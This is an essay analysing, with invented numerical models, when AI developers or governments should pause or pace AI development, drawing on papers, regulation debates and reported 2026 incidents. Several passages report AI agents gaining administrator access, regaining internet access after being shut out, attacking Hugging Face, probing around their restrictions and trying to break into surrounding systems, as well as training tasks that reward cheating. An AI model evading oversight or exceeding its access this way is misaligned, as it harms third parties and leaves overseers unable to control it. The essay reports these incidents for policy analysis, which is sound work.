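A simple model with invented figures illustrates how these speeds affect the decision to stop a system. Suppose a hold costs c dollars an hour in lost work. Evidence about whether the system is dangerous arrives at rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ hours. The system is dangerous with probability p. If it is dangerous and keeps running, a loss of L dollars becomes permanent at rate h, after 1/h hours on average.

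A planner who holds pays for the hold until the evidence arrives, which costs c/λ on average. If she lets the system run, she pays nothing at first, but the loss may become permanent before she learns of the danger. For a dangerous system, the probability of this is h/(h + λ). She should hold if

c/λ < pLh/(h + λ)

Suppose the probability p that a system is dangerous is 5 per cent and the loss L is $10 billion. If the system is dangerous, the loss becomes permanent after an average of 12 hours, while the evidence takes an average of 24 hours to arrive. The probability that the loss comes first is then two-thirds. Letting the system run therefore has an expected cost of 0.05 × $10 billion × 2/3, or about $333 million. Over 24 hours, this is about $13.9 million an hour, and the planner should stop the system if doing so costs less than that.

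In the wild tract model's terms, the quasi-option value of the hold is $500 million if a planner who learned nothing would restart the system. The hold adds only two-thirds of that benefit, because in one case out of three the evidence would arrive in time without it.

| Average time until the loss is permanent | Average time until evidence arrives | Chance that the loss comes first | Hold if it costs less than |
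|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 hour | 8% | $38.5 million an hour |
| 12 hours | 24 hours | 67% | $13.9 million an hour |
| 12 hours | 9 days | 95% | $2.2 million an hour |
| 30 days | 24 hours | 3% | $0.67 million an hour |
| 12 hours | 24 hours if the system runs, 240 if it stops | 67% | $1.39 million an hour |

If evidence will arrive quickly, a planner can justify a hold that is more expensive per day, because the hold will be short. The case for a hold is weaker when harm would take a long time to become irreversible, because the planner will probably learn the truth before then.

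The last row covers learning by doing, where stopping the system also slows the arrival of evidence. If learning takes ten times as long, the hold lasts ten times as long, and the highest hourly cost the planner should accept falls to a tenth. If stopping the system ended all learning, the hold would never end, and the formula would give no reason to start one at any positive cost. As with the wild tract, a small trial may then be the best choice.

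The model assumes that once the planner knows of a danger, she can stop it at no further cost. That assumption failed at OpenAI in July. The company found agents with administrator access to an internal service, shut them out and rebuilt the service, but agents reached the internet again on the day it finished the rebuild. If stopping a dangerous system after discovery works only half the time, letting it run costs more on average, and the planner should accept a hold costing up to $17.4 million an hour.

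The model also has a single planner who counts every loss, but a developer may bear only part of the loss, as private companies do in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. A company that expected to bear a fifth of the loss would hold only if holding cost less than $2.8 million an hour.

### False alarms

With p at 5 per cent, 19 out of 20 holds stop a safe system. If each hold lasts 24 hours and costs $1 million an hour, 20 holds cost $480 million, of which $456 million goes on false alarms. Without the holds, the one dangerous system would cause an average loss of $6.7 billion. At that price, holding is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 278 is real.

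The calculation leaves out how people react to repeated false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training tasks that mistakenly reward cheating. Automated monitors correctly flagged some of them, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

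Under OpenAI's new rules, set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty now leads to a pause, whereas in late May it led to inaction.

A thirty-minute delay may still be too long. In the illustration, a dangerous system has a 4 per cent chance of causing the permanent loss in that time. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the system is dangerous and $10 billion is at stake, the expected loss from the delay is about $20 million. Pausing at once and checking afterward would then be better unless the activity was worth more than about $41 million an hour. If only one alert in 1,000 were real, pausing at once would be better only for activities worth less than about $0.8 million an hour. A developer therefore needs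 to know how often its alerts are false before it can choose a sensible rule for pausing.

Some of the harm from false alarms falls on users. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its next model, Astra, would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems against attack.

Fewer alarms would not necessarily mean less danger. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed that its models could misbehave as severely as they did in the three incidents. It has since added tests for this behavior, but says the most worrying behavior is still difficult to find before release.

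### What the developers stopped, and for how long

Both companies stopped some of their own work after the July incidents. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

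| Developer | What it stopped | Length or dates in 2026 | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | From July 23 | Internal tests after a brief pause, external ones by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Mostly by August 31, with some high-risk tasks still on hold |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July attack | Smaller runs first, the largest on August 28 |
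| OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security standards | From August 7 | Task by task, as work moved to more secure systems |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | With internet access barred |

OpenAI restricted Astra because it might be able to find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws in well-protected systems, not because it had attacked anyone. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability.

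Neither company has published a total cost. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored activities. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At the threshold in the illustration, that would pay for about an hour of holding, but the estimate leaves out the cost of the delayed research.

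OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains better evidence about what is lost by putting a model on hold. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in the work it analyzed fell by 59.2 per cent. OpenAI gave other models 17.2 per cent more, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2 per cent. A hold on one model therefore loses the difference in value between the best use of the computers and the next best, which may be much less than the value of the work it stops.

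That flexibility also limits how much a hold protects. In an OpenAI test based on the July attack, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of attempts when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra, the more capable hacker, never did. OpenAI does not say which models received the extra computing power, so the shift may have moved work to models that were less capable but more likely to misbehave.

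The holds also produced information. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired before it restarted training. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the pause also helped people who had never used OpenAI's models. The company was learning by doing on a small scale while frontier training was on hold.

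IT Brief New Zealand describes a similar sequence with a model that could work for long periods. OpenAI gave the model to a limited group of its staff, halted access when the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions, and studied what had happened. It then added tests and rebuilt part of its monitoring before restoring restricted access.

These holds on AI work are too easy to lift, because the company that loses money while the work is stopped also decides when the evidence is good enough to restart it. OpenAI restarted too soon in early July. By contrast, Europe's hold on GM crops was hard to lift because governments could not agree that the evidence was good enough.

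A developer can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what conditions must be met before restarting. In April 2026, before its incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of them and required every repaired task to pass a new review before reuse. Some flawed tasks still got through.

Outside checks are another safeguard. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organizations, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a trial review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models three weeks before the report.

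Both companies have also called for developers to slow down together, since a developer that stops alone is at a disadvantage to rivals that continue. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

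## Slowing the training of frontier AI models

Calls for AI developers to slow down together began before the incidents of 2026. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. No leading laboratory paused its training. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter, but the leaders of AI companies, apart from Elon Musk, did not.

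By July 2026, employees of those companies, including senior executives, had signed a related statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The statement requests that the U.S. government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*).

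Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In November he proposed a law to limit that rate.

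| Date | Proposal | What it asks for | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter | A stop to training models beyond GPT-4 | Time, after at least six months |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools for slowing down later | No restriction yet |
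| September 2026 | Amodei's first essay | Slower gains in capability, with outside evaluators inside companies | No fixed date |
| November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | A legal wait before a new model helps to improve the next one | 60 to 90 days for each model, which an agency could extend |

### Slowing now and being able to slow later

The 2023 letter called on developers to give up some progress immediately. The 2026 letter does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. It calls for a working way to slow AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and nobody yet has the means to coordinate. Someone who thinks AI should advance at full speed today can therefore still sign it.

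In the wild tract example, the planner keeps her option open simply by leaving the valley alone. The July letter asks governments to create a real option, the ability to slow AI down, which takes more work. A government would have to know what companies and other countries are training, agree with them on who will slow and by how much, and have the legal power to enforce the agreement. All of this takes years to build and is useful only if it is ready before the danger arrives.

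An invented example shows the difference between slowing AI development now and being able to slow it later. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI development will become dangerous enough to need slowing, in which case slowing it would prevent $1 trillion of harm. Any slowdown, necessary or not, costs $300 billion in delayed benefits. Slowing today loses $100 billion on average, even if everyone complies. Being able to slow only if the danger appears is worth 0.2 × ($1,000 billion − $300 billion), or $140 billion.

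However, the tools must be ready before the danger arrives. Suppose they take two years to build, and the danger, if it happens at all, comes after three years on average and is equally likely to arrive in any month.

| When work on the tools begins | Chance that they are ready in time | Most that they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 51% | $72 billion |
| In one year | 37% | $52 billion |
| In three years | 19% | $26 billion |
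| When the danger appears | 0% | Nothing |

Each year of delay removes about 28 per cent of the option's remaining value. The value also falls if the danger is closer. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. If the danger were on average one year away instead of three, tools that take two years to build would be worth $19 billion, while cruder tools that take six months would be worth $85 billion.

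The first tool companies have built is the quick kind. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so they can check whether the company keeps its promises. He compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, about a month after the essay.

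The cost is harder to establish. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that opposes the plan, puts Anthropic's contract with another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, at $1 billion over five years. If that is right, checking one cooperative company costs about $200 million a year. Checking an uncooperative country would cost more. Checks can also put intellectual property at risk. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that the laboratories have not granted full employee-like access for this reason.

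### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a way for a government able to slow AI to decide by how much, without having to know what the companies know. Earlier models of AI regulation included either learning by waiting, as in Acemoglu and Lensman, or learning by doing, as in Gans, while Koh and Sanguanmoo's model includes both.

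In their model, a company chooses a level for its technology in each period. The level can represent how widely people use the technology or how far the company has developed it, and it can never fall. The technology is either good or bad, and society gains more at higher levels if it is good and loses more if it is bad. What people know depends on both the level and the date. For example, a side effect may appear only after many people have used the technology for years.

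The company learns at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble than society would like, either because others bear part of the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator can impose any system of taxes, subsidies and bans. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which she sets in two steps:

1. She works out how fast she would raise the level if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information.
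2. She makes that path the cap. The company pays nothing as long as it stays at or below the cap, and may not go above it.

Because the path depends on what she learns, the cap rises, or stops rising, as information arrives.

In an invented example, a technology has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. For each 1 per cent of full scale at which it is used, society gains $1 billion a year if it is safe and loses $2 billion a year if it is harmful. The company would bear only a quarter of the loss. If the technology is harmful, a year of waiting has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the harm, and a year of use at 10 per cent of full scale has an 80 per cent chance. Wider use does not raise that chance. The table covers two years without discounting.

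| Plan | Value to society | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | −$40 billion | $80 billion |
| No use in the first year, then full scale if no harm appears | $4 billion | $46 billion |
| A cap of 10 per cent in the first year, then full scale if no harm appears | $35.6 billion | $58.4 billion |

Without regulation, the company would go to full scale immediately. A complete pause is better for society, but a low cap, like the small trial of the wild tract, is much better than either. If harm appears, the regulator freezes the cap at 10 per cent.

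### Why no other rule has a better worst case

The regulator does not know what the company has privately learned or how much of the harm the company would bear. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore judge each rule by its result with the company for which it works worst. They prove that no rule does better on this test than the adaptive speed limit.

The proof starts by finding the best result that any rule could guarantee. The company might know nothing that the regulator does not, in which case no rule can beat the path she would choose herself. So no rule can guarantee more than the value of that path.

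The rest of the proof shows that the cap always achieves at least this much. A company at the cap is following the regulator's path. A company that expands more slowly must have a reason, and any reason strong enough to hold back a company more eager to expand than society would hold back society too. In the example, the company wants to expand whenever it thinks the chance that the technology is safe is above one-third, while society should want to expand only above two-thirds. If the company has private evidence that the chance is 25 per cent, it stops voluntarily, and society is better off. If the company thinks the chance is 50 per cent, it expands when it should not, but only up to the cap.

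The 10 per cent cap that provides this guarantee would still cost society $90 billion in the first year if the company had private proof that the technology was safe. A regulator who could trust such a proof would do better with a more flexible rule, but the cap is the best choice for one who can't rule out any kind of company.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also ask whether the regulator would want to keep the rule after announcing it. With many rules, she would not. For example, she might promise a subsidy to companies that reach the cap and later regret paying them to expand when they would rather stop. A company that expects her to change her mind may also behave differently to influence the next rule. The speed limit avoids these problems because the cap in each period is the one she would choose then, given what she has learned. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the speed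 limit is the only rule with the best worst case that she would never want to replace. Governments therefore would not have to bind their successors, which the GM crop case suggests would be difficult.

This result assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society. In the model, she always raises or freezes the cap when the evidence warrants it, so neither Europe's long refusal of GM crops nor OpenAI's early restart in July 2026 could happen.

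### Was the 2023 letter premature?

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 letter premature in hindsight. They argue that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and that continued scaling had taught people a lot about the benefits and dangers. The current version of their paper dates from June 2, 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's models had already broken into an outside system by then, but the company did not yet know.

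The incidents weaken the claim about harm more than the claim about learning. They also do not settle whether the letter was right in 2023, since a decision to wait can be sound even if the news turns out to be good. Whether it was sound depends on how much people could have expected to learn in the six months.

Amodei thinks researchers would have learned very little from a pause in 2023. He writes that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the risks of later models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The strongest objection to any pause on training is that, if knowledge about safety comes from building stronger models, a pause also stops the learning and so has almost no quasi-option value.

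He thinks the situation is different now because current models are capable enough to misbehave in informative ways and researchers have barely begun to study them. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on making models reliably follow human intentions. In terms of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, people learn more from extra time at the 2026 level than they did at the 2023 level, when they learned little. OpenAI's September pause gives this some support because its agents found unknown flaws in its restricted environments during those 11 days.

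People can use a slowdown to prepare, which has value even if nobody learns anything that changes a decision. Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to Punto Informatico, and can repair them whatever it decides about its next model. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if harms become easier to prevent over time. They assume that prevention is no easier at a higher level than at a lower one, which is a further reason to hold the level down while people work on prevention.

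The objection still has some force. A method that keeps today's models under control may fail on stronger ones, and researchers can't test that without a stronger model. The 2023 letter's proposal didn't solve this problem, because it would have prevented anyone from training such a model. Amodei's newer proposal would let developers train one but require them to wait before using it to build the next.

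### The waiting period as a brake

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs and trains its own successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the legal rule he wants. After a large gain in capability, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to make the next generation more capable, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models, during which it can still use them for security and safety research if it judges them safe to use internally.

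A fixed wait has a large effect on fast development but little on slow development. The table shows how many generations of models a developer could produce in a year if each generation took a given number of days of work and the wait could not overlap with that work.

| Work needed for each generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
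| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four model generations a year, however little work each one took, and a 14-day wait would limit it to 26. The longer wait therefore limits the speed of runaway improvement, while the shorter one mainly gives people time to notice it. In practice the effect would be weaker than in the table, because researchers could keep using older models to improve the next one.

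The proposal resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule because an agency could lengthen the wait when the evidence is bad. But their rule caps how far the technology advances, while a wait limits how often it advances, so a developer could respond to a wait by making each generation a larger step. Enforcing either rule also requires measuring capability. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

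### The cost of delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so by his account a slowdown could mean losing lives as well as money. Economists and philosophers have tried to weigh such losses against the risk of catastrophe.

Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma* assumes that AI raises people's consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

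10% × (a year's consumption) > 1% × (the value of a year of life)

or, in other words, as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones takes the current ratio in the United States to be about six. It rises as people become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The answer depends on how quickly this happens. In the common assumption of logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times higher, and there would be a one in three chance that everyone had died. If satisfaction levels off somewhat faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four or five years, with consumption 57 per cent higher and a total risk of about 4 per cent.

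Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lowers the death rate, because they are then weighing lives lost against lives saved. But the planner in his model knows the risks from the start, so slowing down has no quasi-option value, and the results measure only the lost benefits that delay would have to make up for.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell question whether slower progress is safer in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). If society faces a risk every year it spends at a dangerous level of technology, moving through that level faster reduces the total risk. For example, if the risk is 1 per cent a year and a safer level is ten years away at full speed, the total risk is about 10 per cent at full speed and 18 per cent at half speed. Faster growth also makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety.

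Slowing down helps if the danger comes from each step forward and extra time makes the steps safer. If each of ten steps carries a 1 per cent risk at full speed and 0.4 per cent at half speed, slowing down cuts the total risk from about 10 per cent to 4. Amodei's fear of recursive self-improvement concerns this kind of danger. The danger behind the intrusions of 2026 partly grows with time instead, because existing agents can break into systems on any day that companies run them. A limit on training new models would not stop those agents and could keep them in use for longer.

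Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of age or disease. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it keeps their risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's. On those figures, launching it would raise their life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe were 97 per cent.

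That calculation compares launching now with never launching, which is not the choice raised in the letters of 2023 and 2026. A one-year delay would do much less harm than never launching. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it reduces a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe to below about 19.4 per cent. Anyone who believes Amodei's claim that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk should therefore accept a short delay, even on Bostrom's premises. The case for a long delay is weaker, because the safety gained each year will probably shrink while the deaths continue.

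Bostrom reaches a similar view about timing. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, when there is a finished system to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. People who also count future generations would accept far longer delays, since extinction would prevent all of those lives.

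The loss from a slowdown also depends on what it stops. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, doctors and biologists can still use existing models, and small-scale research at the company continues. A ban on training new models would delay the cures that need stronger models.

### Rivals who do not slow

All of these calculations assume that when one planner slows, AI slows, but several American companies are close together and China is not far behind. Anthropic has postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also wrote that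 the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. A 90-day wait that applied only in the United States would use up a quarter to a half of the lead with each generation of models.

This may exaggerate the loss. Chinese developers train some of their models on the outputs of American models, so slowing the leaders might also slow the followers. Thezvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei says and would matter even more if China had to advance the frontier on its own.

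Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

Monitoring can change this. Suppose the developers agree to slow, and each goes back to racing if it catches the other cheating. A cheater then gets 4 if undetected and 1 if caught, so keeping the agreement is better if the chance of detection is above one-third. The monitoring can be imperfect, but it has to catch a cheater before it wins the race.

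The chance required depends on how much each side thinks it could win by racing alone. If each side expected to win 10 instead of 4, the chance would have to be above 78 per cent. Believing that a lead in AI will decide everything therefore makes an agreement harder to keep, whether or not the belief is true. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says he asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in the best model may count for less than manufacturing, energy or alliances.

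Anthropic has argued that if the United States and its allies enforce limits on chip exports and stop Chinese companies from copying their models, they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That lead would give them more room to slow down, but it may also make a joint slowdown less likely. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. President Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it is a small part of the monitoring that a slowdown agreement would need.

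Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is a reason against pausing alone. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, the dispute is about whether verification is possible, and money and time should go into verification. If he would still refuse, the dispute is about what would be lost by delaying.

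### Who sets the pace

Most of the main American developers supported the September essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman agreed the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk expected companies to withhold new abilities from the public rather than slow their research. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips used to train AI, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026).

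Agreement did not stop the releases. A Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, says Anthropic and OpenAI both kept launching frontier models after September, saying they meant to moderate their pace, not halt. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Later that month, it paused new general releases until it could detect misuse better, Freedom Bunker reports.

Critics doubt that companies should decide how fast they may develop AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The American Conservative's article argues that the rules would protect established companies, because only they could afford to comply. A speed limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. This problem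 can't arise in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, which has only one company.

Giving the decision to a government agency carries the risk that officials will slow AI when there is no danger. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, who complains that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. If officials slowed AI in one out of four safe cases, the option in the earlier example would lose 0.8 × 0.25 × $300 billion, or $60 billion, of its $140 billion value, even if the tools were always ready in time. If they did so in more than about 58 per cent of safe cases, it would be better not to have the tools. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the questions of where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them to democratic debate.

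## Passing AI laws before the evidence is in

Amodei's proposed waiting period would need an act of Congress, and members would have to vote on it before anyone knew how dangerous the next generation of models would be. Supporters and opponents of early AI laws both appeal to option value. Opponents argue that a legislature should wait to use its power until it knows what needs regulating, while supporters argue that a government must start preparing now to use that power well later.

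David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change how people use it, but nobody can foresee which changes it will need. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than a rule of always acting early or always waiting. Arrow and Fisher gave planners similar advice in 1974.

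The International AI Safety Report, a review of research by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, calls a related problem the "evidence dilemma". According to the 2026 edition, AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about its risks and which safeguards work is slow to emerge. Governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act on weak evidence, or leave people unprotected if they wait for strong evidence. This problem would remain even if AI never became harder to control, because AI could still harm people while the evidence came in.

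In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser accept that governments can regulate too early or too late. Early railway officials feared that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that waiting for clarity is like letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up. In their view, governments don't face a single choice between acting early and waiting, because they can change their rules as they learn. They also admit that institutions favor stability, so rules tend to persist even when the evidence supports changing them.

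### Unused power as a real option

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, treats a regulator's unused power as a real option, because the regulator can use it to make a rule now or keep it for later. The value of a new rule therefore includes both its immediate net benefits and its effect on this flexibility.

Rinehart argues that when technology advances faster than law, the widening gap is often a reason to wait, because fast change makes it easier to regulate the wrong thing. He adds that the public still has some protection in the meantime, since the federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection law and the power to recall products. He acknowledges that leaving the option to regulate open creates legal uncertainty for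 companies, and that some of them ask for regulation to end it.

The argument for waiting is weakest where harm can become permanent in the meantime. Rinehart briefly answers that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But detection helps only if someone can still stop the harm, and OpenAI's agents had finished their attack on Hugging Face before the company knew about it. Relying on detection is also a reason to pass some laws early, because governments would need companies to report what they find.

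A better argument for waiting is that some laws stop people from learning. Another AEI essay describes the nineteenth-century rule that a man with a flag had to accompany a locomotive on the road. Other road users never learned how fast the machines could go, and according to the essay many more people were hurt after the repeal. It is hard to know how many people the rule protected before then. But if people can learn about a technology only by using it, as in Gans's model, a strict law can prevent them from finding the evidence that would justify repealing it.

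### Is the law or the harm harder to reverse?

Suppose legislators can pass an AI law now or in two years, when they will know whether a certain danger is real. There is a 25 per cent chance that it is. The law costs $10 billion in the first two years, and another $40 billion if it stays in force after that. If the danger is real, the law prevents $60 billion of permanent harm in the first two years and $200 billion of harm later.

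Legislators may fail to repeal a law that proves unnecessary or to pass one that proves necessary. They could instead pass a law that expires after two years unless they renew it. The table shows the value of each choice in this invented example, in billions of dollars, compared with never passing a law.

| Chance of repealing an unnecessary law | Chance of passing or renewing a necessary law | Permanent law now | Expiring law now | Wait |
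|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| 50% | 100% | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| 0% | 100% | 15 | 45 | 40 |
| 100% | 50% | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 30 | 25 | 20 |

In the situation Rinehart has in mind, legislators are sure to pass a law later if it proves necessary, but have only an even chance of repealing a permanent law passed now. Waiting is then better than passing the permanent law, and its quasi-option value is $30 billion, the average cost of an unnecessary law that they avoid by learning first.

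If lawmakers would have only an even chance of passing a necessary law later, they should pass the permanent law now, even though they may be unable to repeal it. The gridlock that keeps an unnecessary law in force also blocks a necessary one. The difficulty of repealing laws is therefore not enough reason to wait unless laws are also easy to pass.

In this example, the expiring law is always worth $5 billion more than waiting, because legislators vote again in two years either way. The two options differ only in the first two years, when the law costs $10 billion and prevents an average of $15 billion of permanent harm. Waiting would be better if the danger would do less than $40 billion of permanent harm in those years.

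### Building the capacity to act

In their Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) use option reasoning to support regulation. They discuss ways to assess AI rules when the costs and benefits are too uncertain, and the worst harms too large, for an ordinary cost-benefit study. One method is breakeven analysis, which calculates how large a rule's benefits must be to cover its costs, much as the sugar beet study calculated the largest tolerable harm.

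Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, but should treat regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Rinehart sees a new rule as using up an option, whereas they see a well-designed rule as containing several. Which description fits depends on how likely legislators are to reopen the rule, which the table shows as the chance of repeal.

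Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares the loss from blocking a safe technology with the loss from allowing a harmful one. If the first loss would be far smaller, regulators should step in at once, and if it would be far larger, they should let the technology spread. Between these extremes they should wait and monitor, perhaps while companies test the technology in a limited trial. Waiting makes sense only because scientists can partly distinguish harmful technologies from safe ones. If they could not, regulators should risk the mistake with the smaller loss. Kaivanto adds that people who distrust the science are in this position, so they split into camps according to which mistake they think is worse.

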